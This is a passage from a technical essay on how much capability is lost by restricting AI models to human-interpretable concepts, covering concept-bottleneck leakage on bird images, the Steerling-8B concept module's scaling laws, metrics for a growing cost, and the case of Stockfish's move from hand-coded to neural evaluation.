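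A positive surplus accuracy is hard to explain without leakage, but the metric misses a lot of leakage. On the robot task, a standard bottleneck with corrected concepts reaches 85.7% accuracy, so the optimal predictor does at least that well. The concept embedding model's surplus is therefore at most 0.1 points, even though its concept-task leakage is nearly twice the standard bottleneck's. Its errors in detecting concepts cancel out the accuracy it gains from leakage.

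Skirzyński and colleagues also tested for leakage by rounding each predicted concept to yes or no before passing it to the label predictor. Rounding changes none of the model's answers but removes any extra information in the decimals. With concepts written by a language model, a standard bottleneck lost 7.8 points after rounding on the robots they intervened on, exactly as much as it lost when given the true values. With the true concept vocabulary, rounding made no difference, and giving the model the true values added 25.4 points.

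The effect can be large on real photographs. On 25 bird species, a bottleneck whose concepts came from an image model was 84.8% accurate, while one trained on human annotations was only 39.6% accurate. After the researchers corrected every concept, the first fell to 44.5% and the second rose to 70.6%. The experiment used one training run, and some of the fall may have come from a label predictor that had not been trained on clean yes-or-no values. Even so, anyone who compared only the uncorrected accuracies would have picked the vocabulary that did worse after correction.

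### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used, is the standard test for concept bottlenecks. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues tested how much of the reported accuracy the concepts can explain. They trained several kinds of classifier using only the attributes that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph, without the image itself. The best was 37.5% accurate, compared with reported accuracies above 70% for widely used concept models.

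The vocabulary looks complete because the species-wide attribute lists, which Koh and colleagues set by majority vote, can identify every species, but these lists describe individual photographs less well. The majority labels agree with the per-photograph annotations only 82% of the time, partly because a leg or tail is often out of view. A model that reported what annotators saw would therefore score about 82% on the majority labels. Bottleneck models score about 95%. They can only do this by recognising the species, or something close to it, and filling in its typical attributes.

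The audit then tested whether a simple classifier could reproduce each model's accuracy from its concept scores.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | From its concept scores | From scores rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model, majority labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Standard bottleneck, majority labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model, per-photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
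| Standard bottleneck, per-photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

With per-photograph labels, the concept embedding model's yes-or-no answers support about the same accuracy as the human annotations. The model's other 29 points of accuracy come from the decimals in its concept scores and from its internal vectors, which a user reading the scores never sees. With majority labels, however, rounding the scores to yes or no removes almost none of this extra information, because the pattern of answers can itself identify the species.

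To find out how species information enters the concept scores, Saralajew and colleagues trained versions whose concept detectors received only small patches of the photograph. A classifier using the concept scores identified species with 72% accuracy when the detectors received the whole image, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Training the 33-pixel version on species as well as concepts raised species accuracy to 55%, but it did so by making the concept scores track species at the expense of the concepts themselves, and concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

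The fall from 72% to 43% suggests that restricting this kind of model to human concepts might lower its accuracy by up to 29 points, far more than the 2.4 points that Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck lost. Small patches also make shapes and patterns harder to see, which would exaggerate the loss. But the 43% still includes some leakage, which would understate it, since the detectors often relied on the head to score the body, wings and tail. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.76 on average, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for those parts' concepts by only 0.14. The 37.5% is not a hard ceiling, because a single crowdworker annotated each photograph and yes-or-no labels discard differences of degree that a photograph records.

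### When leakage is legitimate

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage when the vocabulary is incomplete, but he requires more than a residual that supplies the missing information. His second condition for benign leakage is localisation, which means that each concept representation has a separate part that holds the concept itself. Correcting "black wings" then changes the prediction as much as the true concept warrants and leaves the extra information intact.

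He supports this with evidence that leaky models can respond to corrections at least as well as strict ones. Some stop responding when the vocabulary is incomplete, but training them with all concepts set to their true values made corrections effective again. This training also worked in a network with no bottleneck and no training objective for predicting concepts. He overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values during training, and correcting those neurons afterwards improved its predictions.

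If an ordinary network can benefit from concept corrections, as in that last result, the benefit doesn't show that a model's information passes through the concepts. Correction tests help show whether a person can steer a model, but they can't distinguish a model that uses only human concepts from one that also uses a residual.

Saralajew and colleagues agree that extra accuracy isn't always a defect, and ask only that researchers find its source before crediting it to the concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues similarly exempt models with a declared side channel from their surplus-accuracy test. Whether extra accuracy counts as a defect therefore depends partly on how the information is labeled, because the same hint about a bird's species is leakage inside a concept score but legitimate in a separate channel. The four-way comparison avoids this dispute by treating any leaky model as one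 with a residual, whatever its designer calls it, and requiring a strict model for comparison.

Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment comes close to this, since it includes 22-concept models with and without a residual. The bottleneck's small size probably explains little of the 26-point difference between them, because 22 yes-or-no features could distinguish about four million classes. A freely learned bottleneck of the same size would test this directly.

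## Comparing scaling curves with and without a concept module

To find out whether a constraint reduces capability more at larger scales, researchers have to train constrained and unconstrained models side by side at several scales. Madsen and colleagues did this for language models, though with only two of the four models in the four-way comparison. They conclude that their concept module imposes a small offset that does not grow with scale. They work at Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In June 2026 the company gave invited users access to a platform that runs on Steerling-8B (Guide Labs, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026). However, much of the evidence against a strong reading of the result comes from the company's own tables and appendices.

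### The concept module

The module sits between a model's last layer and the step that turns the final activation into a score, or logit, for each possible token. It rewrites the final activation $h$ as a sum of three parts:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is the sum of the vectors of the active labelled concepts, which come from a library of 33,732. The second, $\hat u$, does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learns on its own. The third, $\varepsilon$, is the remainder. In the finished Steerling-8B, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at each token.

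Language models wrote the labels, and a small annotator model marked which concepts appear in each passage of the training text. Nine human annotators checked a sample of 100 concepts by looking at lists of words typical of each. They judged that 55% of the lists they rated formed a recognisable concept, while 17% were incoherent or noisy. In a blind test on 34 concepts, human annotators gave the machine-written labels an average of 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had suggested. The library is therefore a reasonable approximation of a human vocabulary, with some noise.

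Besides predicting text, the model trains on three objectives. It has to detect the labelled concepts, use the unlabelled ones to reconstruct what the labelled ones leave out, and keep the two groups from encoding the same information. Training also randomly drops parts of $\varepsilon$ to reduce the model's reliance on it.

### Fixed-compute sweeps

A fair scaling curve needs the best model for each compute budget. At six operations per parameter per token, a budget of 6 × 10¹⁹ operations can train 100 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the best size lies in between. Madsen and colleagues trained four to six sizes at each budget, fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of size, and took its lowest point as the best loss for that budget.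 They then fitted a power law through the four lowest points:

$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha_L}$$

The comparison covered ordinary models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens a block at a time, each with and without the concept module. A separate fit to all the runs gave the irreducible losses.

| Family | Compute budgets (operations) | Loss exponent (90% interval) | Irreducible loss in nats (90% interval) |
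|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with module | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with module | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The runs used to fit the scaling curves span a factor of only about 50 in compute, and the budgets of models with and without the concept module overlap across a tenfold range. Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude, but that range depends on including Steerling-8B, which took 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no counterpart without the module.

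### Offset or slope

Madsen and colleagues say in the paper that the module shifts the scaling *exponents* by a small, fixed offset, but in the company's summary they say that the two kinds of model have "the same slope and a small constant gap". These claims differ because the exponent is the slope on a chart with logarithmic axes, so an offset in the exponent means that the gap changes with scale.

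If the exponents were equal, the ratio between the two losses would stay constant, and so would the extra-compute factor. Even then, closing a small gap in loss could take a lot of extra compute. With an exponent of −0.060, making up for a loss that is 2% higher takes 1.39 times the compute, and making up for one that is 5% higher takes 2.3 times. The paper's table of fitted laws lists the exponents but not the coefficients $a$, which set the height of each line, so readers can't calculate the size of the gap from it.

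The exponents differ by more than their intervals allow. Taken literally, the steeper slopes mean that the constrained models catch up. Over a thousandfold rise in compute, the ratio of constrained to unconstrained loss would fall by about 7% for next-token models and 12% for diffusion models. A constrained next-token family that started with a 5% higher loss would match the unconstrained family after a 130-fold increase in compute, and have a lower loss beyond that. The fitted irreducible losses are also lower with the module, by about 0.7 nats in both cases. That can't be right in the limit, because an unconstrained model with unlimited compute and data could learn to make the same predictions as a constrained one.

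Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the fixed library, which gives even the smallest models a full-sized concept module that they use poorly. They don't claim that the module makes large models better. By their formula for compute, the module accounts for about 66% of the operations per token when the underlying model has 10 million parameters, 24% at 200 million, 9% at 1.5 billion and 3% in Steerling-8B.

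This explanation is probably right, but the operations alone account for only part of the steepening. If the best underlying model grew from 200 million to 1.5 billion parameters across the constrained budgets, the module's shrinking share of compute would lower the constrained loss by about 1% relative to the unconstrained one. Over the same range, the fitted exponents imply a relative fall of about 3% for next-token models and 6% for diffusion models. The rest could come from the difficulty of meeting the extra training objectives with a small model, or from errors in the fits.

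The fits may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the exponent for the best model size also changed when the module was added, rising from 0.528 to 0.621 for next-token models and falling from 0.632 to 0.503 for diffusion models. These opposite changes are hard to explain as a single effect of the module. Second, researchers can't compute a diffusion model's loss exactly, so they estimate it by hiding random shares of the text. Four ways of doing this gave loss exponents between −0.039 and −0.071 for the same unconstrained diffusion models, a wider range than the change Madsen and colleagues measured when they added the module. They used one method for both families, which makes the comparison fairer, but another method might have given a different amount of narrowing.

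After subtracting the loss added by the fixed library, the remaining gap could rise or fall with scale. Suppose the library adds 0.08 nats in small models and 0.02 in larger ones, while organising activations around the named concepts adds 0.02 in small models and 0.05 in larger ones. A chart of the total gap would show it falling from 0.10 to 0.07 nats, even though the part due to the concepts grew. Madsen and colleagues could test for this by giving the unconstrained models a module of the same size and training it on meaningless labels. Both families would then have the same added loss from the module, and the difference between them would come from the concepts.

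### The 8-billion-parameter forecast

Madsen and colleagues used their small constrained diffusion models to forecast the loss of Steerling-8B, which took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. A power law predicted 2.25 nats without an irreducible loss term and 2.61 with one. The actual loss was 2.72 nats, higher than both forecasts and 0.11 above the closer one.

The steep slope in the sweep therefore didn't last. The simple power law puts the best loss at about 3.3 nats for the largest budget in the sweep. A fall from there to 2.72 implies an average exponent of about −0.04, roughly half the fitted −0.072. This slope is also shallower than the −0.053 of the unconstrained diffusion models, but those would presumably have flattened too. Without an unconstrained model of similar size, the forecast can only test whether constrained models follow a predictable curve, not whether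 their distance from unconstrained models stays the same.

The fitted laws can't replace the missing model. The unconstrained diffusion family has a fitted irreducible loss of 2.658 nats, which is higher than the 2.61 forecast for Steerling-8B. Taken literally, the fits imply that Steerling-8B would beat every unconstrained diffusion model trained with this recipe, at any scale. The intervals are wide enough to avoid that conclusion, but too wide to give a useful estimate of the gap at 8 billion parameters.

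The forecast miss of 0.11 nats is equivalent to about 1.8 times the compute at the reported slope of −0.072, and roughly three times on the curve used for the forecast, which is flatter at that scale. If the module's compute penalty had grown by a factor of 1.5 between the sweep and Steerling-8B, the loss would have risen by about 0.08 nats at the reported slope. That is smaller than the forecast error, so the comparison could not detect growth of that size.

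The miss isn't good evidence that the cost grew, either. Steerling-8B trained on a different data mixture from the small models, with more code and mathematics. Its pretraining also hid a rising share of the tokens, reaching an average of about 80%, and the team later blamed this schedule for a decline in two benchmark scores during the second half of the run. Either difference could have changed the loss by a tenth of a nat.

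### What the residual channel lets through

A more basic problem is that the module hardly restricts what a finished model can use. Substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into the sum gives $\bar h = h$, so when nothing is dropped, the output step receives the same activation as it would without the module. The module affects the model through its training objectives and the random dropping of $\varepsilon$. The scaling study therefore measures the cost of the objectives and the dropping, not the cost of removing information that has no human name.

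Madsen and colleagues trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without the residual channel, on about 30 billion tokens. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, accuracy was about 36% with the channel and 31% without it. Random guessing gives 25%, so removing the channel eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Validation loss was also higher without the channel throughout training.

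They kept the channel because of this penalty and because they didn't know how it would compound at larger scale. Measuring how the penalty compounds requires comparisons at several sizes, but this comparison covers only one. Even without the channel, the model could use three times as many unlabelled concepts as labelled ones, so restricting it to the labelled concepts would presumably have made the penalty larger.

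Some of the penalty may come from a memory-saving shortcut. The vectors of all the unlabelled concepts are combinations of 256 shared directions, while the model's activation has 2,304 dimensions. Without the residual channel, only the labelled concepts can supply anything outside those directions. A version with unrestricted vectors relied less on the residual channel, so it might also have lost less when the channel was removed.

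Guide Labs' earlier reports were more favourable. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a module with labelled and unlabelled concepts but no leftover term. They trained three sizes of each kind of model, found nearly parallel curves, and called interpretability a "fixed tax". This result is in tension with the later finding that removing the leftover term does substantial damage.

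Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that switching off the residual channel in the trained 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is mildly encouraging, since switching off a channel after training would normally do more damage than training without it. The channel may matter less in larger models. But Steerling-8B was trained to cope with a partly missing channel, and multiple-choice benchmarks can fail to detect a loss of finer information. The test also left all the unlabelled concepts in place.

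### Concept contribution

To track how much a model relies on the residual channel, Madsen and colleagues use a score called concept contribution. Each part of the activation adds a separate amount to a token's logit, and the score is the share that comes from the concepts:

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

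Here $W_y$ is the vector the output step uses for token $y$. The researchers average the score over many predictions. Steerling-8B scored 0.851 after pretraining, 0.876 after a second training stage on a more varied mixture, and 0.893 after instruction tuning.

The score counts unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones, so these figures are not the share of each prediction that people can understand. If the labelled concepts add 0.5 to a logit, the unlabelled ones 8 and the residual channel 1.5, the score is 0.85, although the labelled concepts supply only 5% of the total. The score can also mislead because it uses absolute values. If the labelled concepts add 10, the unlabelled ones subtract 9 and the residual channel adds 1, the residual channel's contribution equals half the logit of 2, but the score is 0.95. Removing the residual channel always gives a perfect score of 1, however badly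 the model then predicts.

Some of the unlabelled concepts look meaningful. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) found one for British spelling and another for broken Unicode characters by looking at which tokens each concept promotes. On a coherence score computed from the model's own vectors, unlabelled concepts mostly fell between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for labelled ones. A language model that judged the concepts by their top tokens rated both groups about equally crisp. People could therefore add some of the unlabelled concepts to the vocabulary later. They would first need to check when each concept is active, since the tokens it promotes show only its effect on the output.

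Concept contribution rose with compute in both families of constrained models, as did the study's other measures of interpretability. For diffusion models, a scaling law based only on total compute has concept contribution approaching 1, which would eventually make the residual channel unnecessary. A law that treats parameters and tokens separately has it levelling off at 0.864, with an interval of about 0.85 to 0.88, which would leave the residual channel about 14% of the total contribution however large the models become. The second law explains 88% of the variation among the small models, and the first explains only 50%. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) argues for separating parameters from tokens because of this better fit and because models with equal compute differ systematically in how they divide it between the two.

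Steerling-8B's 0.876 falls between the two forecasts, 0.915 and 0.844, so the result is inconclusive. The choice of law also changes the conclusion about how well the labelled and unlabelled parts stay separate, because Steerling-8B did better on this than the first law predicted and much worse than the second predicted.

### Benchmarks against other models

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, before instruction tuning, on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

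| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other six models in the table, close to the roughly 10% the paper claims. The paper also says Steerling-8B outperforms models trained on comparable budgets. That holds for LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table and so arguably the closest comparison, scores 10 points higher than Steerling-8B with about twice the compute.

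Training data can easily account for differences of this size. Steerling-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during the second stage of its training. That increase alone adds 4.3 points to the model's seven-benchmark average, more than its lead over either LLaMA2 or DeepSeek. Those two models also date from 2023, and training recipes have improved a lot since then. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 37.4 for DeepSeek and 54.7 for LLaDA.

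The comparison shows that a model trained with a concept module can be useful, which was not obvious beforehand. It can't show how much the module itself reduces capability, because the other models also differ in data, training recipe and architecture.

### Protein models from 24 million to 3 billion parameters

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, provides a second set of sizes to compare. Its models learned to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Their bottleneck has 718 concepts, such as a protein's hydrophobicity, its biological function and the organism it comes from. The models also need an unlabelled channel, because the concept values can't by themselves indicate which amino acid goes where. These values describe the whole protein, so they are the same at every position.

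They measured perplexity on 10,000 antibody sequences and concluded that the constraint caused no significant loss of performance. The table below shows the differences in log perplexity, in nats. A positive number means the concept model had the higher loss.

| Compared with | 24 million parameters | 150 million | 650 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBSTER, a standard protein model | −0.65 | +0.07 | – | – |
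| A model given concept values as input | −0.06 | +0.20 | – | – |
| The same, also trained to predict concepts | +0.05 | +0.16 | – | – |
| ESM2, a standard protein model | – | −0.41 | −0.32 | −0.19 |

In every row, the concept model compares less favourably as size increases. At 24 million parameters, it outperforms two of the three models it is compared with, but at 150 million it does worse than all three. Its lead over ESM2 halves between 150 million and 3 billion parameters. Its perplexity also stops improving, going from 2.48 at 650 million parameters to 2.50 at 3 billion.

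A growing cost would produce this pattern, but the evidence for such a cost is weak. The first three rows have only two sizes each, and the models in the second and third rows were given some true concept values that the concept model had to predict. ESM2 is the only comparison at the two largest sizes, and another group trained it on different data. The gap between ESM2 and the concept model could have narrowed only because both were approaching the lowest loss possible on these antibodies. Ismail and colleagues could have ruled that out by training unconstrained models of 650 million and 3 billion parameters on their own data.

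## Which metrics would reveal a growing cost

The gaps between the protein models are measured in nats, and whether a cost is growing depends partly on the unit. An invented trend shows more clearly how each metric behaves, because the underlying change is known.

### Four generations of models

Suppose a developer trains four generations of models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The irreducible loss is 1.70 nats, and the first unconstrained model is 0.5 nats above it. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining gap, so the unconstrained models have losses of 2.200, 2.054, 1.951 and 1.877 nats. Zero ablation gives a loss of 12 nats in every generation.

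The table follows three possible trends for the constrained models. The extra-compute factors assume that each trend continues at larger scales.

| Trend | Measure | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | Gap (nats) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Constant gap | Loss recovered | 99.49% | 99.50% | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| Constant gap | Matched-compute fraction | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
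| Constant gap | Extra-compute factor | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Constant fraction | Gap (nats) | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| Constant fraction | Loss recovered | 99.44% | 99.61% | 99.73% | 99.81% |
| Constant fraction | Matched-compute fraction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Constant fraction | Extra-compute factor | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Halving fraction | Gap (nats) | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.092 | 0.091 |
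| Halving fraction | Loss recovered | 99.44% | 99.18% | 99.09% | 99.10% |
| Halving fraction | Matched-compute fraction | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Halving fraction | Extra-compute factor | 2.7 | 7.3 | 20 | 53 |

With a constant gap, the fraction of loss recovered rises slightly, but only because the unconstrained loss falls, which increases the denominator. Meanwhile, the matched-compute fraction drops from 0.53 to 0.19 and the extra-compute factor more than quadruples. A developer who tracked only the fraction of loss recovered would conclude that the constraint was reducing capability very slightly less over time.

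If the constraint wastes half of the training compute in every generation, the gap in nats still shrinks to about a third of its original size.

The most worrying of these trends is that the compute fraction halves each generation, and the gap in nats eventually stops reflecting this. The gap rises for three generations and then dips. By the tenth generation it would be down to 0.041 nats, even though the constrained model would by then do only as well as an unconstrained one trained with a thousandth of its compute. The gap shrinks because both kinds of model approach the same irreducible loss, though the constrained ones do so more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.105 instead of 0.15. The fraction of loss recovered stays between 99.0% and 99.5% for all four generations, so a change of test text could hide the trend.

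Which of these counts as a growing cost depends on the question. The extra-compute factor tells a developer how much more compute a constrained model would need to match an unconstrained one. The matched-compute fraction is more useful for judging whether constrained models can compete. A natural threshold here is 0.1, where a constrained model is only as good as the previous generation of unconstrained models. Under the halving trend, the fraction falls below 0.1 in the fourth generation, when the constrained model's loss is 1.969 nats and the third unconstrained generation's is 1.951. Under the constant gap, it would fall below 0.1 in the sixth.

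Nats are the better unit for judging whether the concept vocabulary omits more information than it used to. We would expect the gap to stay constant at 0.05 nats if the vocabulary omits the same information every time and the models are otherwise equally close to their best possible predictions.

Outsiders who can't convert a gap to compute could divide it by the improvement between the last two generations of unconstrained models, which takes only one extra measurement. A constant gap of 0.05 nats is 34% of the improvement from the first generation to the second, 48% of the next improvement and 68% of the one after that. This ratio would at least show whether the gap is growing in terms of compute.

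I would be wary of using any single number to judge whether restricting models to human concepts will reduce their capabilities more over time, but the matched-compute fraction seems the best default. Experimenters should also report the gap in nats, since they have to measure it anyway.

### Completeness, sufficiency and variance explained

A completeness score can stay constant while the constraint causes a rising share of the errors. Suppose four successive generations of unconstrained models answer 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% of a set of questions correctly, chance accuracy is close to zero, and the completeness score is 0.95 every time. Predictions from the concepts alone are then right 76%, 85.5%, 90.3% and 92.6% of the time. They have 1.2 times as many errors as the unconstrained model in the first generation and almost three times as many in the fourth. Reporting both error rates would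 reveal this increase. Neither the score nor the error rates would help on a benchmark that both models have nearly solved.

The exact sufficiency shortfall compares ideal predictors, so it can't show a trend across models, but it is useful for forecasting. With a shortfall of 0.05 nats, the unconstrained models in the invented family would pass the constrained models' floor between the seventh and eighth generations. Usable information does change as models improve, as long as the experimenter updates the predictive family each time. Both need to be measured again when models take on new tasks, because a vocabulary that is sufficient for summarising contracts may be badly incomplete for proving theorems.

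Variance explained does worst on this test. It doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so a constant score of 0.8 is compatible with every row of the table. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than the two Haiku models, but for the same reason, this isn't evidence that text descriptions reduce capability more in stronger models. An experimenter could make the score more informative by measuring how much loss a given reconstruction error adds in each model generation.

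### Autoencoder size and model size

Gao and colleagues found this kind of trend in reconstruction error. They studied a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 features active at a time, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error and had a worse exponent, so enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly.

A small difference in exponents can greatly change the dictionary size needed to reduce error. Suppose the error falls as the dictionary size to the power −0.10 in a small model and −0.08 in a large one. Cutting the error by a fifth then requires a dictionary about 9 times as large in the small model and 16 times as large in the large one, and the difference widens with every further cut.

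Larger dictionaries take a lot of compute to train. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as dictionary size to the power 0.65. If the operations per token grow in proportion to dictionary size, a dictionary ten times larger takes about 45 times the compute. Gao and colleagues expect this pattern to break at some size, since the amount of training data per feature would otherwise keep shrinking.

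These results do not establish that larger models would lose more capability if restricted to human concepts. The autoencoders learned their features without any requirement that the features mean something to people. The error is also measured relative to the variation in each model's own activations, and later layers may not use some of that variation. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could explain why their fits include an irreducible error. If larger models have more of this noise, their autoencoders would need more features without losing any more capability.

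Fixing the number of active features at 32 could also produce the trend. A larger model may represent more things at once, so the limit would restrict it more than it restricts a small model. Allowing more active features might remove much of the difference.

Two models with the same reconstruction error may also be passing quite different amounts of information through their autoencoders. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary is a looser restriction. Each time the dictionary doubles in size, the choice of which 32 features are active can carry up to about 32 more bits.

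The published matched-compute fraction of 10% is for GPT-4 alone. Repeating the measurement on smaller models in the family, with a consistent rule for choosing the dictionary size, would show how the fraction changes with model size. It may fall as it did for the Pythia models, from 0.82 to 0.19 as size increased, but those features, like GPT-4's, were learned.

The result is better evidence that the human labour required is growing. Checking every label in a dictionary of 16 million features by hand, at one minute each, would take about 130 working years. For a model that needed ten times as many features, it would take 1,300. Language models can do most of the labelling, but someone then has to check how often they are wrong.

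### Costs concentrated on a few tokens

Every gap in the four-generation table is an average over tokens. An average of 0.05 nats could mean that every token loses 0.05 nats, or that 1% of tokens lose 5 nats and the others lose nothing. A loss of 0.05 nats lowers a correct token's probability from 0.90 to 0.86, while a loss of 5 nats lowers it from 0.90 to 0.006.

In a 500-token solution to a mathematics problem, both patterns add 25 nats, so the probability of producing exactly that text falls by the same factor. An evenly spread loss may mostly shift probability between equally good wordings, such as "thus" and "hence". But if the five badly affected tokens are the key steps of the argument, the probability shifts to wrong steps and the solution fails.

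The capability cost could therefore become much more serious from one model generation to the next without changing the fraction of loss recovered, the matched-compute fraction or the extra-compute factor, since all three depend on the average loss. Human-concept constraints seem especially likely to cause capability losses concentrated in a few skills, because people are least likely to already have the right words for a stronger model's new skills.

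Experimenters can report how much of the total added loss comes from the worst-affected 1% of tokens. This share is 1% if the added loss is spread evenly and 100% if it is concentrated as above. Experimenters already have the loss at every token, so this takes no extra runs. Some tokens will fall in the worst 1% by chance, so it's safer to identify the affected kinds of token on one half of the text and measure their added loss on the other.

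A test on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, contains about one example of a skill that matters at one token in 100,000. Experimenters therefore need separate tests of hard tasks to measure rare skills. The most informative tasks are probably those that the newest unconstrained model can do but its predecessor couldn't.

Suppose an unconstrained model solves 900 of 1,000 problems, and its predecessor solved 850 of those 900. A constrained version of the new model solves 860 of them, about 4% fewer. If all 40 failures are among the 50 newly solved problems, the constraint has removed 80% of the new model's gains over its predecessor.

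Testing only on tasks that the unconstrained model solved can make the constrained model look less capable than it is. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of solving any given problem on a list of 100. If the experimenter keeps the roughly 50 problems that the unconstrained model solved, the constrained model will solve about 25 of them and appear to have lost half its ability. Running the unconstrained model again on those problems corrects the error, because it will also solve about 25.

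### Chess engines with and without human concepts

Chess is a useful test case because programs have long been stronger than people, and the Elo rating scale has no ceiling at the human level. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, then

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 250 gives 81%.

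The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, unintentionally ran something close to the right experiment. Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Its "classical" evaluation computed that score from concepts that experts had programmed by hand, such as material, mobility and king safety. In August 2020 the developers added a neural network that evaluates positions from basic inputs instead, and for three years the engine could use either method.

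Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two matches between the neural network and the classical evaluation. The network was 93 Elo points stronger in 60,000 fast games on one processor thread, and 89 points stronger in 40,000 games with twice the thinking time and eight threads. The classical evaluation was about 250 points weaker by the time the developers removed it in August 2023, according to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*. Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, tested both evaluations in Stockfish 16 and found a gap of 295 points, with the network rated 3779 and the classical evaluation 3484.

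The capability lost by relying on human concepts appears to have roughly tripled in three years. The comparison also understates how much better the network judges positions, because an engine using it examines only about half as many positions per second and still wins.

Some of the increase comes from unequal tuning. In *Stockfish classical going downhill now*, Uski (December 2020) reported that the engine in classical mode was about 20 points weaker than the last version from before the network. Another forum member explained that developers had made the search discard unpromising moves more aggressively, which works well with the network's more accurate scores but badly with the classical ones. A reply to Pohl raises the same objection.

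Tuning probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Another reply to Pohl mentions that the same rating list already had an entry called "Stockfish final HCE" at 3470. If that is the last version built around the classical evaluation, as the name suggests, then an engine whose search suited human concepts was still 309 points behind Stockfish 16 with its network. This comparison is also biased, because it includes three years of other improvements to the engine.

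The 2020 and 2025 figures also come from games against different opponents. Stockfish's developers warn that ratings from different pools are difficult to compare, and that accurate measurements at this level typically take tens of thousands of games. I don't think these problems alone explain the increase from about 90 points to 295, but its exact size doesn't mean much.

A bigger problem is that only the network was still being developed. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* describes the classical code as frozen since the network's introduction. The test therefore compares a fixed set of concepts, combined by a fixed formula, with an unconstrained alternative that kept improving. A network trained with only the concept values as input might have used them better than the handwritten formula did. Testing one would show how much of the gap comes from the concepts themselves.

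Elo alone can't establish whether the capability cost is growing. Between the two 2020 matches, the available computing increased by a factor of up to 16, and the cost of using the classical evaluation fell slightly in Elo but rose considerably in the ratio of wins to losses. The network's lead fell from 93 to 89 Elo points, while its wins per loss rose from 2.8 to 4.8. The share of draws also rose, from 45% to 61%. Strong players draw more often, which compresses differences in rating.

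The loss from relying on human concepts was also concentrated in positions where neither side was far ahead. After adopting the network, the developers kept using the classical evaluation for positions that a large difference in material had nearly decided, because it was fast and accurate enough there. Removing it from that role reduced the engine's strength by only about 2 points.

### What AlphaZero learned and what people can learn from it

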